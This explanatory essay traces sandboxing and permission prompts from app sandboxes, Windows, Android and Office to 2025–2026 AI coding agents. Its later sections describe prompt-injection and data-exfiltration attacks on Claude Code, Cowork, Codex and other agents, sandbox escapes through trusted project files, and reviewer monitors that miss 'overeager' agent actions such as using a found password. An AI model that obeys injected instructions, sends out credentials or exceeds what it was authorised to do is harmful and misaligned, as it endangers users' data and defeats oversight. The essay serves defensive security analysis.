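Security fixes face the same pressure. The 2025 runc patches deliberately blocked a risky set-up in which a link in an image pointed to something that did not exist. A survey of public images suggested that this was extremely rare, but more than one distributor complained, and Sarai restored support while advising against using it. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) fixed a further problem that the new version of runc had caused for some users.

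Developers also withdraw exceptions less often than they add them. Blochberger and colleagues compared successive versions of the Mac App Store apps and counted more than twice as many added entitlements as removed ones. Some of those additions probably came with new features. The Linux evidence is more encouraging. About 30% of the apps changed their policy over ten months, and about 90% of the permissions they added were narrow. The messaging app Signal, for example, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to particular folders.

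Dunlap and colleagues' results suggest that packagers will use a narrower permission if someone provides one. Snap's older permission for sound had security problems, and 40 of the apps switched to a safer one for playing audio once it was available. The number of exceptions may therefore rise while the policy gets tighter, because its tightness depends on how much each exception allows, alone and in combination with the others.

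Few people can judge the combination. An app's developer chooses its entitlements, a framework's developers decide how it opens files, and an administrator may add a shared folder later. Mac users cannot easily see an app's entitlements or even whether it has a sandbox. Lin and colleagues found that container settings interact in ways that are hard to follow, because each restricts the kernel in a different way. For example, two separate protections may keep a container from reaching a USB device, and an administrator who makes the device available through either one can undo the other.

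### Four replies and their costs

*Stricter defaults* have the best evidence behind them, because nearly all App Store apps now have a sandbox. They work even when nobody thinks about the policy. Kubernetes applies the idea to containers through the baseline level of its *Pod Security Standards*, which forbids settings that lead to known ways of gaining privileges. It rejects a whole pod if any container in it breaks a rule, so one careless setting can't undermine the rest.

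The drawback is that some software stops working. User namespaces, for instance, can cause problems with shared files because an account inside the container no longer matches the same account on the host. Developers may also move their software to where the rule doesn't apply. Blochberger and colleagues wondered whether this explained why some Mac apps had a sandbox only in their App Store version, but did not investigate.

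*Generated policies* would spare packagers from guessing what an app needs. A tool can run a program and record what it uses, and Snap already has a mode that logs forbidden actions instead of blocking them. Like Systrace's training runs, this approach misses features that nobody tried. Analysing the program's code could find those features, but Linux apps are written in many languages and can reach the same resource in several ways. Dunlap and colleagues considered such tools worthwhile but hard to build.

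*User-space kernels* such as gVisor make bugs in the host's kernel harder to reach, but the extra layer slows programs down, especially those that make many system calls. gVisor also imitates Linux incompletely, so a program that relies on a missing feature will fail.

*Small virtual machines* give each container or pod its own kernel. Kata Containers, an open-source project, does this and works with ordinary container tools. Each virtual machine needs memory for its kernel and takes time to start, and the host has to support virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines do not. Reeves and colleagues' list, which covers 2016 to March 2021, includes three vulnerabilities in gVisor and five in Kata. These counts are a poor guide to which is safer, since they depend partly on how many people were looking for flaws.

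Both approaches help against the attacks that gained root in Lin and colleagues' tests, but they help much less when an exception is too broad. If an administrator shares a writable home folder with a small virtual machine, a program inside the machine can still change the folder's hidden settings files, which the host will then run.

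## 2007 to 2022: permission prompts and the people who answer them

Developers, packagers and administrators usually set a sandbox's exceptions before a program runs, when they cannot know what a particular user will want the program to do. The user may know, so many systems ask the user before granting some access. Windows, Android and Microsoft Office all relied on these prompts for years, so there are good records of how people respond to them.

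### Three ways to ask

Before Windows Vista came out in 2007, most home users ran every program with administrator rights. In *User Account Control* (2008), Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, reports that 75% of machines had a single account with full rights. Programmers had come to assume their software could change anything on the computer.

Vista gave each administrator two identities, an ordinary one for daily work and a powerful one for changes to the whole system, such as installing software. When a program needed the powerful identity, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to continue or cancel. The prompt appeared on a separate desktop so that malware could not alter it.

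These prompts protected users less than they seemed to. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich wrote in 2007 that the approvals were "conveniences and not security boundaries". The dialog showed which program would receive the rights, but it could not show what the program would do with them. Once approved, the program might also load settings and extensions from the user's ordinary account, where malware could have changed them.

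On Android, an app needs a permission to use anything outside its sandbox, such as the camera or the list of contacts. Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 permissions. The developer declared which ones an app needed, and Android showed them to the user just before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. According to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021), later versions replaced the list with prompts that appear when an app requests sensitive data. iPhones already used such prompts.

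Macros are small programs inside Office documents that can automate a spreadsheet or install malware. Office opened documents with macros switched off and showed a bar with a button to enable them. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), attackers typically persuaded people that the document was important and that they had to enable macros to view it.

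### People who do not read the question

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers designed the laboratory study to check for this. Without mentioning security, they asked participants to find and install a shopping coupon app, then asked what had been on the screen before installation. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the list was there, and ten did not know it existed.

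The two methods therefore gave almost the same figure. In a study four years later, 13% of participants opened the permissions to view them, according to *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020).

One likely reason is habituation: people stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times without harm. About 90% of Android apps showed permission warnings. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said, without being asked, that they used to read it. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying. This evidence comes from a few people's recollections. Felt and colleagues did not test habituation directly by showing the same people warnings repeatedly and measuring how their attention changed.

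Microsoft saw signs of the same thing. In Vista's first months, half of all sessions had at least one prompt, with a session defined as the time from login to logout or up to 24 hours. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were answering "out of habit". The same concern arose again when AI agents began asking for approval.

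The high approval rate is weaker evidence that people approve prompts out of habit than it looks. Most people who start an installer want to install the program, so even someone who read every prompt carefully would approve most of them. The laboratory result is stronger evidence, because people who cannot say why a prompt appeared probably did not think carefully about their answer.

### People who read it and cannot judge

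Felt and colleagues also tested whether people understood the permissions. Each of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight, or 3%, got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea of a permission but misjudged how much it allowed.

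Some of the confusion came from Android's wording. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

In the laboratory, the researchers asked participants whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. The permission list showed what the app could do, but to rule out texting, participants had to know that Android had a separate permission for it. A participant with some Android programming experience got this wrong too.

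*Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (2019) describes Android's permissions as both too fine and too coarse. Some referred to parts of the phone that few users had heard of, while others gave an app more access than it needed. Combinations of permissions were also hard to judge, as with the Mac's entitlements. The paper proposes describing permissions in terms that users recognise, such as which websites an app may visit.

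Developers found the permissions confusing as well. For *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. They ran it on 940 apps and found that about a third requested more permissions than they needed. They also checked 40 of the apps by hand. The tool had flagged 18 of these, and 17 of the 18 did have unnecessary permissions.

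More than half of the apps that requested unnecessary permissions requested only one, which suggests that their developers were trying to request only what they needed. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 methods, but the researchers found 1,259 that required permissions. Developers guessed at the rest and copied code from message boards. Some may have requested extra permissions deliberately, because Android would not automatically install an update that requested new ones. Each unnecessary permission gave users another warning about something harmless.

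### When a sensible yes covers too much

Someone who lets a map app use their location to find a restaurant has probably made a good decision. But the permission may still apply the next day, when the app is running in the background.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

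Many of these requests were trivial, such as checking whether the phone was online. But apps also obtained locations, text messages or browsing history, or sent texts. This happened about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds on average, which was too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time. Wijesekera and colleagues also rejected the iPhone's method at the time, which was to ask only on the first request, because people would then be approving later uses they could not see.

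Android showed an icon when an app used the phone's GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, mainly because apps could work out the location from phone masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks instead.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, for a total of 149 of 423 (35%). In about half of those cases, they thought the app did not need the data for what it was doing; one participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

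These participants gave coherent reasons once they knew which app had asked, for what and when. However, they were answering in an interview, where blocking a request couldn't break the app as it might in real use. When an earlier system, AppFence, withheld data from apps or gave them false data, a third of the apps tested lost some of their functions.

Permission to run a document's macros could also outlast the user's need for it. Once a user enabled them, Office treated the document as trusted from then on. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* confirms that these approvals remained valid after the company changed its default.

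Cloud accounts have a similar weakness. Microsoft (2025) describes malicious apps that ask people for broad access to their accounts. Once granted, the access lasts until someone revokes it, even if the user changes the password, which is the usual response to a stolen account. Such attacks were rare, making up about one in 200,000 of the identity attacks Microsoft counted in spring 2025.

### The case for blaming the prompt

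Approving prompts without much thought may be a sensible use of time if nearly every prompt is a false alarm, even though these results can make users look careless.

Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 comes from malware. A user who approves everything makes one mistake in 1,000 prompts. A careful user might recognise the malware nine times out of ten but also mistake 2% of harmless programs for malware. That user would probably stop the attack, but would have to read all 1,000 prompts and would refuse about 20 programs that they wanted. Careful users face this problem whenever real attacks are rare.

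Fathi's account of Vista gives this view some support. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. Running a program downloaded with Internet Explorer often produced two warnings in a row about the same decision. One user complained of being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". When Microsoft tried new designs that showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing the prompt, compared with 13% before. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability would predict this kind of improvement. The test did not show whether people would refuse malware.

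The objection to this view is that some mistakes do far more harm than others. Reading a prompt takes a few seconds, while enabling one macro can let ransomware into a company. Someone who approves every prompt can therefore save time for years and still let in a seriously damaging attack. Clearer wording in prompts also helps less when the attacker writes most of what the user sees, as in a document with text explaining why its macros are necessary.

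### Asking less often and for less

One remedy is to show users fewer prompts. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered Vista's prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, largely because developers had stopped requiring administrator rights unnecessarily. The share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because people install less software as a computer gets older. By default, Windows 7 also did not prompt users when they changed Windows settings themselves, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Computerworld reported that Microsoft had promised users about a third fewer prompts.

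The change in developers' behaviour was probably the prompt's greatest success, and it did not depend on anyone reading the prompts carefully. There is less evidence that users became more selective when they saw fewer prompts. Home administrators approved 91% of prompts after Vista's first major update, slightly more than before, though the remaining prompts may have been more legitimate.

For Android, Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carried no clear risk. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, Felt's group concluded in related work that Android could grant most permissions automatically and ask users about only 16% while the app was in use.

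Another remedy is to make permissions expire. Android 11, released in 2020, let people give an app access to the camera, microphone or location "only this time", with the permission lapsing soon after they leave the app. This prevents an app from keeping access unnoticed for weeks. But people who use the app every day have to answer the prompt every day, which may bring back habituation.

A third approach treats something the user is already doing as permission, instead of asking a separate question. Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed it under the name user-driven access control. In the Mac's file dialogs, for example, picking a file gives the app access to that file alone.

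Similarly, an Android app could open the phone's own camera app, let the user take a picture, and receive that picture without permission to use the camera itself. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% were already taking pictures this way.

This approach gives users no extra prompt to ignore, and the access matches what they chose. It cannot cover requests made while the user is not interacting with the app, such as when a navigation app has to keep tracking location with the screen off. Most of the requests that Wijesekera and colleagues recorded were made without such interaction. Users can also pick more than the task needs. Felt and colleagues suggested the approach as a way to avoid dialogs but did not test how well it protected people.

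### What happened when Office stopped asking

The best evidence about changing a default comes from Office. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block macros in files from the internet. The technology site Thurrott quotes Microsoft's explanation that users could enable macros "by clicking a button" and were doing so unknowingly.

Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to downloaded files and email attachments. If a document with this label contains macros, Office now blocks them and shows a banner with no button to enable them. Previously, users could enable macros with one click, and text in the document could urge them to do it. Users can still unblock the macros by removing the label in the file's properties, and a company can exempt folders, websites or publishers that it trusts.

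Microsoft began previewing the change in April 2022 and later extended it, but withdrew it from the main version of Office in July because of negative feedback from users, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reports. Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July.

Attackers had already begun to move away from macros. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that their use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 in the first month to just over 21 in the last, according to Computer Weekly. Most users did not yet have the new default, so it could not have blocked most of these attacks. Attackers were probably preparing for it, and for an earlier change that disabled an older type of Excel macro. The figures also fluctuate with the activity of a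 few large criminal groups, but the decline lasted. In 2023 IBM's security researchers saw 93% less spam containing documents with malicious macros than a year earlier.

Over the same months that Proofpoint saw macros decline, campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file, such as a disk image or an archive, holds other files. Windows labelled the container as coming from the internet but did not always label the document inside, so Office might not treat the document as a download. Other containers held a shortcut that started the malware without a macro. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC Ireland, 2022) reported a similar shift and attributed it to the new treatment of macros.

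No single method replaced macros. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) describes criminals trying one technique after another and copying those that seemed to work. The new default therefore took away an easy, dependable method and forced attackers to keep experimenting. These figures count attackers' methods rather than victims, so they do not show whether fewer people were infected overall.

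Some attackers later got users to run the malicious code themselves. In a technique called ClickFix, a message tricks people into pasting code into their own computer. SC Media, summarising Microsoft's findings for 2025, reports that ClickFix became the most common way for attackers to get in. The technique shows a weakness in treating a user's act as permission, since people who paste in code they do not understand have not agreed to what it does.

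## 2025 and 2026: agents on the user's own computer

Coding agents revived the permission prompt. At launch, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reports that users tired of the prompts within weeks. They approved about 93% of them, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

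Anthropic has since put more effort into limiting what its agents can reach. Its May 2026 account of this work covers three products and several failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who often complains that sandboxes are poorly documented, called the account "fantastic".

### Three products and three sandboxes

Anthropic contains its models differently in each product, depending on which files the agent needs and whether the user can judge what the agent is doing.

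On the chat website claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot touch the user's computer, and an escape would endanger Anthropic's systems and other customers instead. The drawback is that Claude cannot access the folders on the user's computer, and its own files last only for the session.

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. Anthropic relied on approvals at first, since most developers can read a command and know what it does. It then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on Macs and Bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and change those in the working folder, but by default they cannot use the network. Most routine commands no longer need approval, and approval prompts fell by 84%.

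In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox still decides whether to sandbox each command. A hidden instruction or a tired user can therefore cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Its users often cannot tell whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that always applied. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, using the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Access to a folder can be read-only, full, or full except for deleting files. The user's passwords and keys stay on the host. For each session, the virtual machine gets a limited token that can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

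This protects the rest of the computer, but a misbehaving agent can still damage whatever is in the chosen folder. Outside researchers have also found weaknesses in the boundary itself. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they got Cowork to reach files on a Mac and that Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

### How Codex and Zed compare

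OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the agent in the code editor Zed have much the same default policy as Claude Code. Commands can change files in the project folder but cannot use the network. Both products use Seatbelt on Macs and Bubblewrap on Linux. If the agent needs more access, it has to ask. Zed shows the user the access requested and the agent's reason for the request.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A user can therefore turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, leaving Codex to do what it can within the sandbox's limits. OpenAI also runs a version of Codex in containers on its own servers. This version can download software during set-up but works offline by default afterwards, and any passwords or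 keys needed for set-up are removed before the agent starts.

Codex and Zed both protect part of the project folder from the agent. Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, keeps its records in a hidden folder that can also contain hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically. Zed does not let the agent even request permission to change this folder, because the hooks would run outside the sandbox. Codex makes this folder and the folders for its own settings read-only. Both products close the route that Dunlap and colleagues found in Flatpak, where an app could change a settings file that another program would run.

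Reading is less restricted. OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer by default. This does limited harm while the network is off, but the risk grows as soon as the user allows a connection. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that let users make particular files unreadable and allow only named websites.

Windows was harder because it had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or Bubblewrap. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI rejected two of Microsoft's own sandboxes. One was meant for apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex may run any tool a developer has. The other was a disposable virtual machine, which would have separated Codex from the developer's actual files and tools and was not available on Windows Home.

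The first sandbox OpenAI designed itself blocked the network by changing settings that programs usually check before they connect. A program that ignored these settings could still reach the network. Wiesen points out that even benign software would sometimes ignore them, because some programs have their own networking code. OpenAI then redesigned the sandbox to run commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account's network access. Setting up the new design requires an administrator's permission, which OpenAI had deliberately avoided requiring in the first design.

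### Whether people read the prompts

As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that OpenAI uses to review Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

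An experiment provides better evidence. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task with an agent. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

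Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is a more direct test of habituation than the Android studies were. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. They also worked in a test environment where they had no project of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code.

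By the summer of 2026, people in ordinary use approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, rather than one command at a time. The difference in rejection rates fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that controls should match the user's own idea of what needs protecting, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with for reasons unrelated to safety.

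Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. About half of active users of its command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow nearly any command. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". Python is a programming language, so such a command can do almost anything a program can.

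### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by having a reviewer model answer most of the requests. In Claude Code this is called auto mode. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick check clears most actions, and the reviewer reasons longer about the rest. If it refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

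Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from real use by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised, such as using a password it found. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

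In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the reviewer would treat that request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Phone permissions had a similar problem, because users who reasonably agreed to one thing also allowed something else.

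The tests of the two companies' reviewers used different cases, so the results below do not show which is better.

| Reviewer | What it had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 94% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the paid study | 89% |
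| Codex, April 2026 | Generated overeager actions | 90% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Generated prompt injections aimed at running code or taking data | 99% |

In the paid study, the reviewer stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the reviewer had allowed. Using the testers as well as the reviewer would therefore have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

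These comparisons measure the reviewer against ordinary users, but a determined attacker is a harder test. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had been optimised against an older model. The same month Anthropic published this result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he estimated worked 80% of the time. As Willison recounts, the attack tricked Claude Code into running harmful code hidden among downloaded files. In a few runs Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command to do so.

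Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents that might face such attacks also need a sandbox. Neither company claims otherwise. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that its reviewer examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and can make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer is not meant to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

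### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Developers often download other people's projects to look at them. When someone opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project act before the user had answered.

In the simplest case, the project contained a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read this file before asking the user whether to accept the folder, so the command ran even if the user would have refused. The programmers had assumed that reading a local folder's settings at startup was harmless. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it neither reads nor runs a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat such files with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

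Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists two patched flaws of this kind in Claude Code. One let a project run its own code before the user had agreed, and the other could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API key. Rashidi compares the first to the gap between check and use that defeated the system call filters. But the attacker did not have to win a race here, because Claude Code acted before any check.

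The permission rule was sound, but the steps happened in the wrong order, so a better-worded prompt or a more attentive user would have made no difference.

### An instruction that came from the user

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an employee could be tricked into misusing Claude Code. The researcher sent an ordinary-looking email asking a colleague to run a prompt, and the colleague did. The prompt contained routine set-up steps along with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials (the keys to an online computing account) and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

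The figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees would fall for the email. Still, it contrasts sharply with Claude's resistance to instructions hidden in the material it reads. On one benchmark of such attacks, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, and a series of 100 attempts that adapted to its responses succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time.

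Defences inside the model check for conflicts with what the user wants, and they treat instructions typed by the user as the user's wishes. In the exercise, the user had entered the instructions, so these defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The attack has much in common with ClickFix.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. The sandbox could have kept the credentials file out of Claude's reach, and egress control could have stopped Claude from sending it to the outside address. Neither limit requires anyone to judge whether the request is genuine.

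After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's messaging system, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork's network allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this access to steal files. The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, let the upload through because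 the address was approved.

Anthropic's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but this leak led them to see each entry as a capability grant. Anthropic's API can answer questions and store files for many customers, and the key sent with a request determines which account it affects. A rule based only on the address therefore permits every function for every account to which the agent has a key. The attacker exploited this by putting a key in the file.

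This exception was too broad, like the Tymshare compiler's licence to write to a whole directory. Cowork needed to send requests on behalf of one user, but the exception allowed requests on behalf of anyone. The agent was also a confused deputy.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a new proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to the API only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

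Whoever controls the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a check placed inside it. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that researchers gained full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and removed its network restrictions. However, Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

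Anthropic notes that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had all been reliable across its products, but the proxy it had written itself failed. Mature components have had years of attacks to expose their faults. Custom components are still necessary, however, because no general-purpose hypervisor can check which Anthropic account a user owns.

The new proxy fixes one entry on one allowlist. The same problem exists with other services, and their owners may not provide a token that makes the check possible. OpenAI limits its own use of Codex to a list of expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This reduces the number of services an agent can reach, but not what it can do at each one.

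An approved server may also pass data to an attacker. In October 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service where developers run code from agents. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) explains that an agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates, which identify the parties to a connection. The agent could make an approved server contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox would never communicate with the attacker directly, so its records would look normal.

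Vercel's filter relied on the assumption that data sent to an approved server would stay there. There was no patch when Smalley's report appeared on 13 October. AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out.

### Files that other programs trust

An agent can also affect the rest of the computer without using the network. In July 2026 researchers at Pillar Security published seven ways to get past the boundaries of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case the agent could do this without breaking the sandbox, just by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

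An agent that could write only inside the project folder could still affect the rest of the computer, though the makers of these tools had assumed otherwise. A software project contains many files that control what other programs do. A code editor may read a file listing tasks to run, find and start the project's copy of Python, or use Git to check the state of the project. These programs run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. They were built when people wrote such files, and they treat an agent's settings the same as a person's.

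Cohen and colleagues describe four patterns. In several of the findings, *project settings acted as code*, as in the examples above. Another sandbox relied on a *denylist*, which permits everything not explicitly forbidden, and the list missed a route available in macOS. A third tool kept a list of *"safe" commands* but checked only the command's name, even though its options can make it do something quite different. In the fourth pattern, which affected three of the four tools, the agent could reach a *privileged service* outside the sandbox. The service was Docker's manager, and the danger of giving containers access to it was already well known.

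OpenAI and the company behind Cursor patched the flaws in their products. Google classed the two flaws in Antigravity as hard to exploit, because a user would first have to trust a project containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch them. Google's assessment is reasonable for a careful user with a few familiar projects, but it is less reassuring for developers who regularly open strangers' code, which is a common reason to use a coding agent. Pillar sells products that address this problem, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but the patches confirm that most of the flaws were real.

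Making certain folders read-only, as Codex and Zed do, blocks the known routes, but it is still a kind of denylist. One of the flaws in Cursor arose because Git's folder can have a different name from the usual one. Cohen and colleagues suggest running the helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote so that other programs can treat them with caution. The first would stop some helpers from doing their job, and the second requires changes to many programs that have nothing to do with AI.

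### The costs of stronger isolation

In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, an earlier comparison of 14 sandboxes for agents, Cohen and Fogel (2026) rated small virtual machines the strongest kind but noted that they often limit how long a session can last. They also argued that putting the user's cloud credentials in a virtual machine is not meaningfully safer than putting them in a container, because isolation protects only what is outside the sandbox.

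At first, Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, including the part that consults the model and decides what to do next. Anthropic valued this because no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all and could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the decision-making part onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

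The part of the agent that reads untrusted material and chooses actions now runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that code the agent runs can reach. That is plausible for code, but security now depends more on how the agent handles what it reads.

The same split can also improve security. Willison published tools in November 2026 that keep the agent outside a sandbox and send its code inside to run. A proxy can then add a password or key to a request as it leaves the sandbox, so the code never has access to the credential.

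Anthropic also moved the programs that connect Cowork to databases and other applications on the user's computer out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were difficult to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to run on the host because they worked with other programs there. Anthropic now treats these connectors like any other software the user installs, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. Each connector they approve is another exception to the sandbox, because the virtual machine does not limit what the connector does.

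Finally, isolating an agent makes it harder to monitor. Many companies install security software on every computer to watch for suspicious programs, but that software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of what the agent did, but acknowledges that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A weaker sandbox with better visibility may be better for a company that must be able to inspect its computers. An intruder in a well-isolated machine can do less harm outside it, but may go unnoticed for longer.

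### Research in separate compartments

Anthropic's failures involved settings, permissions, network rules and the user's own behaviour, and a defence against one did little to prevent the others. Researchers mostly study these subjects separately. Rashidi sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of agents' actions into 17 categories and found that papers in different categories rarely cite one another.

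Researchers have tested both strong isolation, such as virtual machines, and detailed permission systems against attackers, but have almost never tested them against each other on the same tasks. A buyer choosing between the two therefore has little evidence of how they compare.

Researchers also seldom test new defences against known weaknesses in policies. One group collected 1,709 real denylists of commands and had a language model look for ways round them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. None of the papers on isolation in Rashidi's survey tested its design under those conditions.

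Two groups of researchers use different terms for what Rashidi considers the same problem. One studies agents that check a web page or file and then act after it has changed. The other studies the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, where a tool can change after the user has approved it. Anthropic cites such changes as a reason to be more cautious about remote tools than local ones, whose code a user can inspect and keep fixed.

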